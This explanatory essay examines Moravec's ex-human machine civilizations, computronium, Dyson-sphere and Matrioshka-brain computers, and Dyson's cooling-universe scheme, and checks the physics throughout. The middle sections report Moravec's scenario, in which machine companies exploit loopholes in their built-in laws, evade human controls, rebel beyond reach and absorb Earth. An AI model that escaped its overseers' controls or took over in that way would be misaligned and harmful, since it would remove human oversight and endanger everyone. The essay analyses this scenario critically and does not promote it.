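A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars has room for 10⁴¹ cities, so 10¹¹ such galaxies have room for 10⁵². Moravec wrote 10⁵¹, a tenth of what his own figures give. The 10⁵² cities would hold 10⁵⁸ human-scale inhabitants.

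To get the 10⁵⁶ atoms Moravec counts, his machines would have to take apart roughly a tenth of the Sun. The Sun contains more than 99.8% of the solar system's mass, and everything else together comes to only about 10⁵⁴ atoms. With the planets alone, the machines could store 10²⁸ cities, and with the Earth alone, 10²⁴.

The cities would need energy to run as well as room for storage. If the Sun's entire output went into erasing bits at room temperature, at the Landauer limit, each of the 10⁵⁴ bits could be erased only about once every three months. Colder machines and reversible operations would improve on this. Without them, most of the 10³⁰ cities could only be stored, with nobody in them thinking at anything like a human pace.

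### How much the Bekenstein bound allows

Moravec considered a hundred atoms per bit conservative. For the ultimate limit he used the Bekenstein bound. For a mass of m kilograms inside a sphere of radius R metres, it works out to

I ≤ 2.6 × 10⁴³ × m × R bits

The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and a radius of 6.4 million metres, so its limit is 10⁷⁵ bits, the value Moravec gave. His other values are close. The last column of the table shows how much the same objects could store at a hundred atoms per bit.

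| Object | Bekenstein bound (bits) | Moravec's value (bits) | At 100 atoms per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen atom | 4 × 10⁶ | 10⁶ | less than one bit |
| Human body | 2 × 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Earth | 10⁷⁵ | 10⁷⁵ | 10⁴⁸ |
| Solar system, out to Neptune | 2 × 10⁸⁶ | 10⁸⁶ | 10⁵⁴ |

Moravec concluded from the figure for the human body that one person's mass could hold a quadrillion individuals, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind. The multiplication is correct, since 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ is 10⁴⁵. But the bound is only a maximum, and approaching it would require a working design.

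Moravec did sketch how one might beat a bit per atom: convert the atom's mass into many photons, or particles of light, and store a bit in each. A photon with a longer wavelength has less energy, so the same mass yields more of them. They also take up more space and take longer to read, and they tolerate less heat. A mass m yields

N = mcλ / h

photons of wavelength λ, where h is Planck's constant. If the wavelength can be no longer than the container, N grows with mass times size, just as the Bekenstein bound does. For a hydrogen atom it comes to about 76,000 X-ray photons, roughly a sixtieth of the number of bits the bound allows.

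Nobody knows how to turn an atom entirely into light on demand, or how to keep X-rays in a space that small. A more basic problem is that the photons would not hold one bit each. Waves nearly as long as their container fit into it in only a few patterns, and photons in the same pattern are identical, so they cannot be read separately. If the whole Earth became light confined to the Earth's present volume, that light could hold at most about 10⁵⁶ bits. Its temperature would be nearly a billion degrees, and the bound would still be ten billion billion times higher than its capacity.

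### What happens to the humans

In Moravec's scenario, someone who leaves Earth, escapes the predators and arrives as an upload in a mature cyberspace has to earn a living there. Memory and processing time are the necessities of life. Some entities convert new matter into cyberspace, and others solve engineering problems, sell programs that buyers add to their own minds, or work as agents, bankers and artists. Those that earn less than they cost to run shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

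Moravec noted that people in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after twelve hours. An uploaded human mind therefore needs a simulated body and surroundings to keep its sense of reality, and by his figures these take a thousand times more storage than the mind itself. An artificial mind of equal ability could do without them.

An uploaded human mind is also slow at business. It has to see other programs as animals or demons, data as books, and payments as gold coins. The simulation has to produce these scenes, and the mind then has to turn them back into the abstract facts they represent. Artificial minds deal with the facts directly. Moravec compared the upload to someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. He thought a few people might make a living from "human-flavored art", and that the rest would feel great pressure to change.

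They would first drop the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and keep only the details they notice. Still at a disadvantage, they would replace their innermost ways of thinking, one by one, with programs bought from artificial minds. Moravec said that the resulting mind, however wonderful, "could in no sense be considered any longer human."

This casts doubt on Moravec's story of the surgeons who replace a brain bit by bit. No single step in cyberspace looks like a death either, yet by his own account nothing human remains at the end. He could reply that the surgeons install parts that do the same job as the old ones, while the upload buys parts that do a different job. But then the person survives because the new parts do the same job, and replacing them gradually makes no difference to survival.

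The people who stayed on Earth have a longer, easier life until the bubble reaches them. *Robot*, in a passage that Fehlinger copied, warns that "the genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever." The machines that guard Earth are conservative and somewhat backward, and they cannot stop the bubble from rebuilding the matter they are made of. Moravec told Platt that he didn't think humanity would last long, but that the takeover would be "swift and painless." In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his summary of *Robot*, he welcomes the machines as humanity's children.

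He also thought the bubble would record what it consumed. Earth's people might continue inside it as simulations without noticing any change, and the minds there might replay human history many times. But if a copy of a person's pattern is not that person, the conversion would kill everyone on Earth.

The absorption could hardly be both instant and unnoticed. A front moving at nearly the speed of light crosses the Earth in about 0.04 seconds. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week, so doing it in 0.04 seconds would take the power of more than ten million Suns. The front could pass quickly and leave slower machines behind to dismantle the planet, but then people would have time to see what was happening.

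### Whether competition forces the conversion

Hanson (1998) complained in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that another of Moravec's articles, on the prospects for machine intelligence, made no attempt to anticipate and answer objections. The same is largely true of what Moravec wrote about the Exes.

Moravec's argument for conversion assumes that an Ex gains more from an extra kilogram of computer than from an extra kilogram of anything else. That is plausible at first, when most of the Ex's matter is doing nothing. But a computer needs collectors to supply power, radiators to shed heat, and machinery to repair damage from dust and radiation. An Ex that keeps converting matter on a fixed share of sunlight will eventually have more computer than it can run. Competition would then push it towards the best mixture of parts, and there is no reason to expect that mixture to be pure computer.

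Moravec also assumes that cleverness beats strength. If a simple barrier or a crude weapon can keep out a much more intelligent neighbour, a settler that stops improving its mind can survive as long as it maintains its defences. Much of the scenario depends on how attack and defence would compare among such machines, which is unknown.

Secure property rights would change the outcome even if cleverness did win fights. Moravec is inconsistent about whether Exes would have them. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, minds trade memory and store it in banks, which makes sense only if something stops the strong from taking it. In *The Age of Robots*, the strong do take it. The difference matters most to anyone who is slow but owns a lot. An early settler who never converted its matter would lose everything without secure property rights. With them, it would become relatively poorer as others advanced, but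 it could keep what it had and live on the rent.

Moravec relied on this kind of protection for humans on Earth, who do no work and live on the income from robot companies. He didn't expect private ownership to support them for long. According to Dewdney, *Robot* predicts that capitalism will end within a century because companies that waste resources on paying their owners will lose out to companies that don't. Taxes then replace the dividends, so human retirement depends entirely on whether voters can make the companies obey.

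Platt objected that the system seemed fundamentally unstable, since the companies might exploit loopholes in their built-in laws and the remedy was more built-in laws. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws that controlled them, and that this would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

In Moravec's scenario, orphaned divisions exist because nobody planned for the bankruptcy of a company with a laboratory in the asteroid belt. A law could require every division in space to shut down or pass to a new owner when its parent company fails. Voters could also refuse to let ex-humans leave with the means to grow without limit, although Moravec feared that people would then transform themselves in secret on Earth. A single Ex that evaded these controls would not necessarily win, because it would start small, and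 law-abiding companies would already have orders to suppress it and far more resources.

Such control would be hard to keep up for long. Tipler's argument that no government could rule a galaxy seems much weaker within one planetary system, where a signal from the Sun reaches Neptune in about four hours. But to minds that live a year in every second, four hours is more than 14,000 years. A rebellion on the far side of the solar system could develop for that long before the first report of it arrived.

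### Whether decency would last

If nobody governs the Exes, humans depend on their good character. Moravec gave three reasons for optimism. Ex-humans will start out decent, and he asked why any of them would choose to become a psychopath. Ex-companies will probably keep much of the corporate law they were built with. And decency benefits the Exes themselves, because they live a very long time and remember everyone they deal with. Humans can keep track of about two hundred relationships, while an Ex could keep records on billions of others, as a credit bureau does.

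The third reason can be made more precise. Suppose that cheating a partner brings a one-time gain G and costs the cheater a benefit B in every later deal, because word gets around. If the chance of another deal after each one is p, the expected number of later deals is p/(1 − p), and honesty is the better policy as long as

G < B × p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, honesty is the better choice only if G is smaller than B, but at p = 0.99 it is better even if G is 98 times as large as B. Long lives raise p, so Moravec was right that they favour honesty.

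But his own scenario weakens this effect. A reputation has to belong to someone, and Exes constantly rebuild themselves, merge and split. Moravec wrote that the boundaries of identity become "very fluid" in cyberspace. A cheater could divide, merge with a respected partner or return in a new form, and others would have to work out who was responsible for what. The gain from cheating could also be enormous, since an Ex that absorbs its partner gets everything the partner owned.

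The other two reasons are weaker. Moravec says the laws built into orphaned companies will lose their importance as the companies redesign themselves, but later in the same essay he says the companies will probably keep much of corporate law. Both statements could be true if an Ex changed almost everything except its constitution. But constitutions also evolve, and selection favours those that help an Ex last and spread, whether or not they are decent. An indecent constitution could arise by accident and do well without any Ex choosing to become a psychopath.

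Even if honesty survived among the Exes, it might not help humans, because reputation protects those whose future business is worth having. An Ex could keep every promise to its equals and still absorb a newcomer from Earth who had nothing to sell, and its equals would have no reason to stop trading with it.

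## Computers the size of planets and stars

Moravec described minds turning matter into computers but didn't design them. In the late 1990s, other futurists, many of them on the Extropians' mailing list, tried to design such computers. They asked how large a single computer could be, where it would get its power and how it would get rid of its heat.

They called its material computronium, meaning matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. The word originally had a narrower meaning. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli, at MIT, designed the CAM-8 machine to run cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same simple rule, based on their neighbours. With the right rule, a grid can imitate a material, such as a flowing gas. Toffoli (2021) dates the work on CAM-8 to 1987–1993, and Chen, in an article for the American Physical Society, says the pair coined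 the term "programmable matter" for it in 1991. The word "computronium" is at least a year older, since Science News' *Computronium* (1990) described it as an "element" that imitates.

When a member of the mailing list asked where the word "computronium" came from, Leitl (1998) replied with a passage by Margolus. In it, Margolus predicts that the most powerful computers of the distant future will be "macroscopic crystalline arrays of identical invertible computing elements." By 1998 the list was using "computronium" for any ideal computing material, whether or not it imitated anything.

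### The most a kilogram could do

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd published a calculation in *Nature* of the ultimate limits for a one-kilogram computer. The limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where h is Planck's constant, so the number of operations per second is at most

4E / h

By Einstein's E = mc², a kilogram has an energy of 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Sandberg's *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), which drew on an early version of Lloyd's paper, gives a memory of 2.13 × 10³¹ bits for a kilogram in the form of light in a one-litre box. The Bekenstein bound for the same mass and volume is about 10⁴² bits.

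Nobody could build this computer. Nearly all of the energy in ordinary matter is in the form of mass and can't be used for computation, so the whole kilogram would have to be converted into radiation. The box would then contain the energy of a 20-megaton bomb, at roughly 600 million degrees. The pressure of the light on the walls would be almost 200 million times what Sandberg calculated diamond could withstand. Compressing the kilogram into a black hole instead would give a computer that evaporates after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

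Sandberg began his discussion of speed limits with Landauer's warning that "the trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Landauer said that anyone can write a formula like this one on a napkin and win an argument over lunch.

### What the Sun could power

Computers made of ordinary matter reach a much lower limit, which depends on energy and heat. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and at 300 K the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A computer that used all the Sun's light at that temperature could therefore erase at most

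3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second

Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power at 40 trillion bits a second. If each bit requires one erasure, the Sun could power about 3 × 10³³ brains.

A colder computer gets more from the same light, because the cost of erasing a bit falls in proportion to temperature. But it also has to radiate all the energy it receives, or it would heat up until it came apart. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant, so the area it needs is

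A = L / σT⁴

with L for the Sun's output. Running ten times colder makes ten times as many erasures possible, but requires ten thousand times the area. The table shows this for a shell around the Sun that radiates from its outer surface. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Temperature | Erasures per second | Radius of shell | Area, compared with 300 K | Time for light to cross |
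|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 K | 7 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.4 AU | 1/16 | 7 minutes |
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.7 AU | 1 | 29 minutes |
| 100 K | 4 × 10⁴⁷ | 15 AU | 81 | 4 hours |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 170 AU | 10,000 | 2 days |
| 10 K | 4 × 10⁴⁸ | 1,550 AU | 810,000 | 18 days |

An online post, *The theoretical computational limit of the solar system*, gives a limit of 1.47 × 10⁴⁹ bits a second by assuming that the computer runs at 2.73 K, the temperature of empty space. But a radiator at that temperature absorbs as much heat as it gives off, so no radiator, however large, could cool the computer.

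The builders would run out of material long before that. Wright (2023) estimates in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun needs roughly the mass of the Earth. Sandberg put the solar system's matter outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium, at 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms, or 28 Earths. A shell at 30 K made from all of this matter would be only about a hundredth of a millimetre thick, and one at 10 K would be about 80 times thinner.

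Any of this is still far away. According to Wright, all the solar panels that people have put into Earth orbit cover about a tenth of a square kilometre, enough to block roughly one part in 10¹⁹ of the Sun's light.

### Bradbury's nested shells

The idea of capturing a star's whole output was much older than the mailing list. In 1960 Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with orbiting structures, which astronomers now call a Dyson sphere. He pointed out that the waste heat from these structures would be detectable from far away.

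Robert Bradbury, a futurist and technology writer, proposed using such a sphere as a computer. An encyclopedia entry, *Robert J. Bradbury*, traces his idea to discussions in late 1997. It dates his detailed manuscript, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later cited, to July 1999. That month, in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) told the mailing list that he had named his design the Matrioshka brain, after Russian nesting dolls. He said that an idea needs "a cool name" to become popular.

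A Matrioshka brain consists of several shells of computers, one inside another. The innermost shell runs on sunlight, and each shell's waste heat powers the next, cooler shell outside it. *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a message to the list from December 1999, places each shell as close to the star as it can be without melting, to keep signal delays short. Materials would vary with temperature, and the message's candidates include titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond, silicon and high-temperature superconductors. The outermost shell would radiate at close to the temperature of empty space.

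Bradbury thought that a single shell would use about 30% of the Sun's energy and that nested shells could use 80–90%. He estimated that the whole structure would have between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ times the thinking capacity of the human population. Using Moravec's figure for the human brain and the population of six billion at the time, that comes to between 2 × 10³⁸ and 2 × 10³⁹ bits a second. This is far below the ceiling of 10⁴⁷, and Bradbury's estimate didn't rely on perfect computers.

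In *Matrioshka Brain* (2017), an article in an undergraduate physics journal, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues calculated that a Matrioshka brain could supply 9 × 10¹⁸ times the electrical power used by Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer. TaihuLight carried out nearly 10¹⁷ calculations a second. At the same efficiency, a Matrioshka brain would carry out nearly 10³⁶, though each calculation involves many bits.

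### Whether the extra shells help

Wright set out to find the best that any Dyson sphere could do, whatever its technology. He found that a single shell at temperature T, around a star with a surface temperature of T*, can perform at most

r = (4/3) × (L / kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

operations a second, if each one erases a bit. The factor 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than the simple Landauer calculation assumes. The last factor allows for the entropy that arrives with the starlight, which the shell also has to get rid of. For the Sun and a shell at 300 K, the result is 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, slightly above the simple estimate.

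The formula also shows what a second shell would add. Since (1/T) × (1 − T/T*) equals 1/T − 1/T*, an inner shell at T₁ computes in proportion to 1/T₁ − 1/T*. An outer shell at T₂ runs on the inner shell's heat and computes in proportion to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. Adding the two gives

1/T₂ − 1/T*

which is exactly what the outer shell could do alone. The inner shell gains nothing, and the builders still have to construct and maintain it. If the machinery that turns heat into power is imperfect, the inner shell actually reduces the total. Wright concluded that "Matrioshka brains are not computationally ideal."

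This result applies to computers that work at the Landauer limit. Today's computers use far more energy, and Wright allows that nested shells might be worthwhile if each operation takes a fixed amount of energy at any temperature. In that case, reusing energy is an advantage. With shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, the work available inside the structure adds up to 3.6 times the Sun's output, whereas the work available from a single shell can never exceed that output. Bradbury's design therefore makes more sense for inefficient computers than for those at the Landauer limit. But more than half of the gain comes from the three coldest shells, which also need the most material.

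Wright's results favour small, hot structures. With limited material, it is best to build as close to the star as the parts can survive, because the stronger light there outweighs the extra energy each bit requires. Once a shell is complete, its speed grows only with the fourth root of its mass, so doubling the mass makes it about 20% faster. A civilization with enough material for a second shell could instead double its total computing speed by building around another star. Bradbury also acknowledged that growing larger brings "diminishing returns on investment", though his reason was signal delay.

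Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) reports a proposal by Laughlin, Adams and colleagues to make computers from the carbon-rich dust that condenses in the winds of dying stars. Clouds of these computers would run at 150–200 K, according to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021).

### Sandberg's planet, swarm and star

The mailing list also discussed an alternative to the Matrioshka brain called the Jupiter brain, a planet-sized computer built as a single object. Its advantage is that signals have less far to travel. Sandberg estimated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could span at most 30,000 kilometres before signal delays began to slow it down. Faster minds would have to be smaller or divide their work among parts that mostly act alone, as the human brain does.

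The difficulty is heat. A ball's volume grows faster than its surface, so a larger ball has less surface through which to cool each cubic metre. If every cubic metre produces P watts, the largest radius that stays below a temperature T is

r = 3σT⁴ / P

A human body produces roughly 1,400 watts of heat per cubic metre. A solid ball of computers with the same heat output per cubic metre would reach 1,000 K at a radius of only 120 metres. Bradbury considered Jupiter brains obsolete for this reason. He argued that a Jupiter brain would melt if it used a star's full power, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through its interior.

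Sandberg worked out three examples, which he named Zeus, Uranos and Chronos. The table gives his figures but corrects the power available to Uranos, which he put at a quarter of what his assumptions imply.

| Design | Form | Temperature | Power | Erasures per second | Typical signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Diamond-like ball, 9,000 km in radius | 4 K | 10¹⁰ W | 2.6 × 10³² | 0.03 seconds |
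| Uranos | Swarm around a Sun-like star at 1 AU | 395 K | 1.2 × 10²⁶ W | 3 × 10⁴⁶ | 11 minutes |
| Chronos | Ball of quark matter, 100 km in radius | about 10⁹ K | 7 × 10³⁹ W | 7 × 10⁵³ | 0.0003 seconds |

Zeus, the Jupiter brain, has 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. It is nearly as large as a diamond ball can be, since at a radius of about 9,800 kilometres the pressure would crush the centre. Its processors are 0.3 millimetres wide and form a layer only 1,350 metres deep at the surface. Most of the interior holds the optical links between them. The processors switch every trillionth of a second, so a wait of 0.03 seconds for an answer from a distant processor lasts 30 billion steps.

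Sandberg gave Zeus 5 × 10³⁷ processors and up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, but the layer he described has room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ processors, which would perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second at one operation per step. He apparently used a radius a thousand times too large. He added that each processor could contain many smaller ones working in parallel, which would raise the total.

Uranos is a Dyson sphere made of separate orbiting parts. It can erase about a hundred trillion times as many bits as Zeus, but its parts are much farther apart. Sandberg suggested combining the two, with Uranos doing the processing and Zeus-like balls in more distant orbits storing the results. In *M-Brain memories*, Bradbury (1999) also expected such minds to need more and more storage as they aged.

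Chronos is the most extreme design. Its builders merge half the stars of a cluster into a ball of quark matter, which is even denser than an atomic nucleus, and spin it to keep it from collapsing. Spinning couldn't prevent this, because the ball has 250,000 times the mass of the Sun, and that much mass becomes a black hole within a radius of about 740,000 kilometres. At a radius of 100 kilometres, the ball would have far too little angular momentum to avoid becoming one, even if its surface moved at the speed of light.

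### Computing without erasing

Zeus can run on so little power only because it hardly ever erases anything, and the Landauer limit doesn't apply to reversible operations. An ordinary AND gate isn't reversible. It takes two bits and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. If it outputs a 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, and the gate has destroyed the information about which one it was. Adding two numbers also destroys information, unless the computer keeps one of them and can recover the other by subtracting from the sum.

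The physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be made reversible. The computer keeps a record of its steps, copies the final answer into blank memory, and then runs the steps backwards, which clears the record without erasing it. Sandberg, citing Bennett, says this need not increase the running time by more than a constant factor and requires only slightly more memory. In 1982 Toffoli and Edward Fredkin described an idealized reversible computer made of billiard balls that collide without friction. The "invertible" elements in Margolus's description of future computers would be reversible in the same way.

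Nearly all of Zeus's operations would have to be reversible. At 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations and 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second, only about one operation in 200 million could erase a bit. The rest would have to give off almost no heat, even though Zeus's processors run very fast and real devices generally give off more heat per step the faster they run.

Errors also put a limit on reversibility. Correcting a wrong bit is an erasure, because several faulty states all have to become the same correct one. Heat causes some of these errors by knocking a bit over the energy barrier that holds it in place. For n bits with barriers of height E, the energy that goes into correcting such errors is proportional to

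n × kT ln 2 × e^(−E/kT)

Cooling therefore greatly reduces thermal errors. For a barrier about as strong as a chemical bond, 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the exponential factor is about 3 in 100 billion at 300 K and less than 1 in 10³¹ at 100 K. Cosmic rays cause errors at any temperature, so Sandberg included a shield in his design for Zeus. Wright similarly points out that reversible Dyson spheres would still have to get rid of the entropy their errors produce.

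Observing the outside world also uses energy. A reversible computer can clear its intermediate results by running backwards, but it can't clear its observations this way because it can't reverse the outside events that produced them. As observations accumulate, it has to keep adding memory or use energy to erase data. Sandberg noted that a planet-sized civilization could avoid this energy use by ignoring everything outside itself.

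## Dyson's scheme for thinking forever in a cooling universe

Computers built around stars will stop running when the stars burn out. Dyson estimated that even the longest-lived stars will have gone cold in about 10¹⁴ years. In *Time Without End*, he asked whether intelligent life could keep thinking after that, using only the energy it had saved.

In *The First Three Minutes* (1977), the physicist Steven Weinberg spent 150 pages on the birth of the universe and five on its future, and concluded that "the more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless." Dyson replied that nobody can calculate the far future without considering life, because intelligent beings may change what happens. He promised arguments that would be "rough and simple but always quantitative".

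Dyson first considered what would happen to an open universe left to itself, assuming that the laws of physics never change and protons never decay. After about 10¹⁹ years, most stars would have escaped from their galaxies. Black holes as heavy as the Sun would evaporate in 10⁶⁴ years. By 10⁶⁵ years, even solid rock would flow like a liquid, because its atoms would occasionally slip past one another by quantum tunnelling, which lets particles cross barriers they lack the energy to climb. Over far longer times, tunnelling would turn any large lump of matter into a black hole, which would then evaporate. If the smallest possible black hole has the mass Dyson thought most likely, only dust grains less than about a tenth of a millimetre across would last forever, and life in the very distant future might have nothing else to build with.

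### A colder copy of the same life

Having assumed that consciousness depends on structure, Dyson could ask what happens when the same structure runs colder. His answer is the "biological scaling hypothesis". Suppose that someone copies a creature, quantum state by quantum state, so that every energy in the copy is λ times what it was in the original. In symbols,

H_c = λUHU⁻¹

where H describes the energies of the original, H_c those of the copy, and U matches the states of one to the states of the other. The copy lives in surroundings whose temperature is also λ times the original. Dyson's hypothesis is that the copy is alive and has exactly the same experiences, but that everything in it happens at λ times the speed.

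The reasoning comes from quantum mechanics, where the rate at which a system changes is proportional to its energy, so halving all the energies makes everything take twice as long. Halving the temperature as well keeps the random motion of heat equally strong relative to the creature's own processes. Dyson called the hypothesis plausible but said that no experiment could yet test it. He also warned that it applies to a series of different creatures, each built for its own temperature, and not to a single animal as it cools. A cooling snake, for example, slows much more sharply than the hypothesis would predict, because its chemistry suits one range of temperatures.

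If the hypothesis is right, a creature at temperature θ measures its life in subjective time:

u = f ∫ θ dt

Dyson set f at 1/300 per kelvin per second, so that a person at 300 K has about one moment of consciousness each second. A copy at 3 K would have one every 100 seconds and wouldn't notice the slowdown.

He then needed a measure of how much a creature has to process to stay conscious. He used the entropy it produces in each moment, which he called its complexity, Q. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, so one second produces

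Q = 200 / (300 × k ln 2) ≈ 7 × 10²² bits

which Dyson rounded to 10²³. For humanity as a whole he took 10³³. These are generous figures. Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, point out that much of a person's heat has nothing to do with thinking.

The power that a creature needs is

m = kfQθ²

with k in units that suit bits. One factor of θ appears because each bit of entropy costs less energy at a lower temperature, and the other because moments come less often. At half the temperature, a creature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought costs half as much. In a 1998 recording, Web of Stories' *Survival in an older and colder universe*, Dyson explained that life depends on the ratio of signal to noise, not on absolute amounts of energy, and that cold therefore favours it.

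Cooling alone seems to be enough to allow endless thought on a finite supply of energy. If the temperature falls as t⁻ᵅ, the number of moments grows without limit when α is at most 1, and the total energy stays finite when α is more than 1/2. Any α above 1/2 and up to 1 would meet both conditions.

### Why cooling alone fails

The creature also has to get rid of its heat. In the cold of the far future it can do so only by radiating, and Dyson proved that the power a body can radiate is at most proportional to Nθ³, where N is the number of electrons it contains. The heat it produces falls only as θ². Each time the temperature halves, the body produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate only an eighth as much. Below a certain temperature it can't keep up:

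θ > (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² K

Dyson took N to be 10⁴², the number of electrons in the Earth's biosphere. For humanity, the lowest workable temperature is then 10⁻²¹ K.

At that temperature, a moment of consciousness would last about 10¹⁶ years, and all of humanity would run on about 3 × 10⁻³⁵ watts. The energy the Sun puts out in an hour would sustain it for about 10⁵⁷ years. But because the temperature could fall no further, neither could the power, and any finite store of energy would eventually run out.

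### Living less and less often

Dyson's solution was hibernation. During each sleep, the living part of the society becomes so cold that its metabolism practically stops, while its radiator stays warm and continues to release the heat left over from the last waking period. If the society is awake for a fraction g of the time, its subjective time and average power become

u = f ∫ gθ dt and m = kfQgθ²

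and the lowest workable temperature is multiplied by g. A society that sleeps more can therefore live colder. Dyson let the waking fraction fall in step with the temperature:

g = θ/θ₀ = (t/t₀)⁻ᵅ

where θ₀ is the present temperature of life and t₀ the present age of the universe. Both the temperature and its lower limit now fall together, so the society never reaches the limit.

What remains is to choose α. Subjective time now grows as the integral of t⁻²ᵅ, which is infinite if α is less than 1/2. The energy used grows as the integral of t⁻³ᵅ, which is finite if α is more than 1/3. Dyson chose 3/8, which gives

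u = 10¹⁸ × (t/t₀)^(1/4) and m = kfQθ₀² × (t/t₀)^(−9/8)

The first expression grows forever. The second, integrated over all future time, equals exactly 8t₀ times the starting power. An endless future therefore uses as much energy as living at today's rate for eight times the present age of the universe.

The table shows how this schedule would go, with t₀ at ten billion years.

| Age of universe (years) | Temperature when awake | Time awake | Average time per moment | Moments lived | Energy spent |
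|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 300 K | all | 1 second | 0 | 0% |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 K | 1 part in 1,000 | 12 days | 10²⁰ | 90% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.0003 K | 1 part in a million | 32,000 years | 10²² | 99% |
| 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ K | 1 part in a billion | 32 billion years | 10²⁴ | 99.9% |

Each row after the first uses nine-tenths of the remaining energy. From the third row on, the number of moments lived is a hundred times that in the row above.

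For a society as complex as humanity, the total energy is 6 × 10³⁷ ergs, or 6 × 10³⁰ joules. Dyson compared this to eight hours of the Sun's output, though at the modern value of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the Sun emits that much in about four and a half hours. The difference hardly matters because Dyson rounded Q to a power of ten, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. He added that the energy of a galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times as complex.

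The schedule works only if space stays colder than the society. In Dyson's open universe, the temperature of space eventually falls as 1/t, much faster than the society's, which falls as t^(−3/8). An accelerating expansion can stop the fall in the temperature of space. In a collapsing universe, Dyson found no schedule that gave infinite subjective time.

Dyson similarly concluded that two societies could exchange an unlimited number of bits by radio using a finite amount of energy, because lower-frequency photons carry less energy and background noise falls as space cools. With a kilogram of electrons in the transmitter and another in the receiver, a permanent channel would need roughly as much energy as a large power station produces in a year. He didn't design either device, and said he had shown only that such a system doesn't obviously contradict known physics.

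### A memory that never fills

A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms eventually fills up, and Dyson thought immortality would hardly be worthwhile if people had to erase every trace of their origins to make room for new experience. He suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the universe expands and the stars move apart, the number of digits to which observers can measure the angle grows as the logarithm of time.

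A memory that stores information in angles grows very slowly. If the precision improves in proportion to time, each angle gains one bit every time the age of the universe doubles, or about 300 bits between now and the year 10¹⁰⁰. Dyson admitted that such a memory would severely limit how fast anyone could acquire permanent knowledge.

Slow memory growth can be enough to prevent repetition. Sandberg worked out the minimum in a 1998 message to the Extropians' mailing list. A machine with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ possible states. Once it has been through them all, it has to return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, unless it has added at least one more bit. Its memory therefore has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps it has taken. On Dyson's schedule the number of moments grows as t^(1/4), so the memory required grows in proportion to log t. The memory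 in Dyson's scheme does grow logarithmically, though he had not chosen that rate for this reason.

### Energy levels and the growing cloud

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, physicists at Case Western Reserve University, argued in their 1999 paper that no civilization can think forever, however the universe expands. They summarized the argument for general readers in *The Fate of Life in the Universe* (Scientific American, November 1999). Another 1999 paper, *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, accepted their conclusion.

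They first calculated that even in an infinite universe, a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy and matter, because expansion thins out what remains faster than any machine can gather it. Dyson's scheme already assumed a finite supply of energy, so that limit doesn't affect it. But the limit on matter does affect anything that has to be built, including memories and clocks.

Their main objection to the cooling scheme comes from quantum mechanics. A body of fixed size can't have just any energy. It has a lowest state, and then a gap before the next one. If the gap is E and the temperature is far below E/k, the body is almost never in the higher state, and the power it can radiate falls by a factor of about

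e^(−E/kT)

This falls much faster than Dyson's θ³. The body can no longer get rid of heat, and soon it can't change its state at all.

Frautschi (1982) had already noticed this problem for life made of solid matter in *Entropy in an Expanding Universe*. The smallest vibration in a solid has a wavelength about as long as the solid itself, so a larger solid has a smaller gap. Frautschi concluded that solid life would have to keep growing as it cooled. By his formula, a solid ball the size of the Earth hits its limit at a few times 10⁻¹⁵ K, a temperature Dyson's schedule reaches after about 10⁵⁵ years.

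Frautschi found another, seemingly fatal difficulty with solids. Tunnelling scrambles solid matter at a fixed rate however cold it is, so repairs must also continue at a fixed rate, which takes infinite energy over infinite time. Because Dyson's society lives ever more slowly, after about 10¹⁰⁷ years a single moment of its consciousness would take longer than the 10⁶⁵ years in which its body flows like a liquid.

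If the scaling hypothesis holds exactly, the energy gap is not a problem, because the copy's gaps shrink in proportion to its temperature. The difficulty is building the copy. The charge and mass of the electron are fixed, and they determine the strength of chemical bonds, so nobody can make a brain of ordinary molecules with all its energies a million times smaller.

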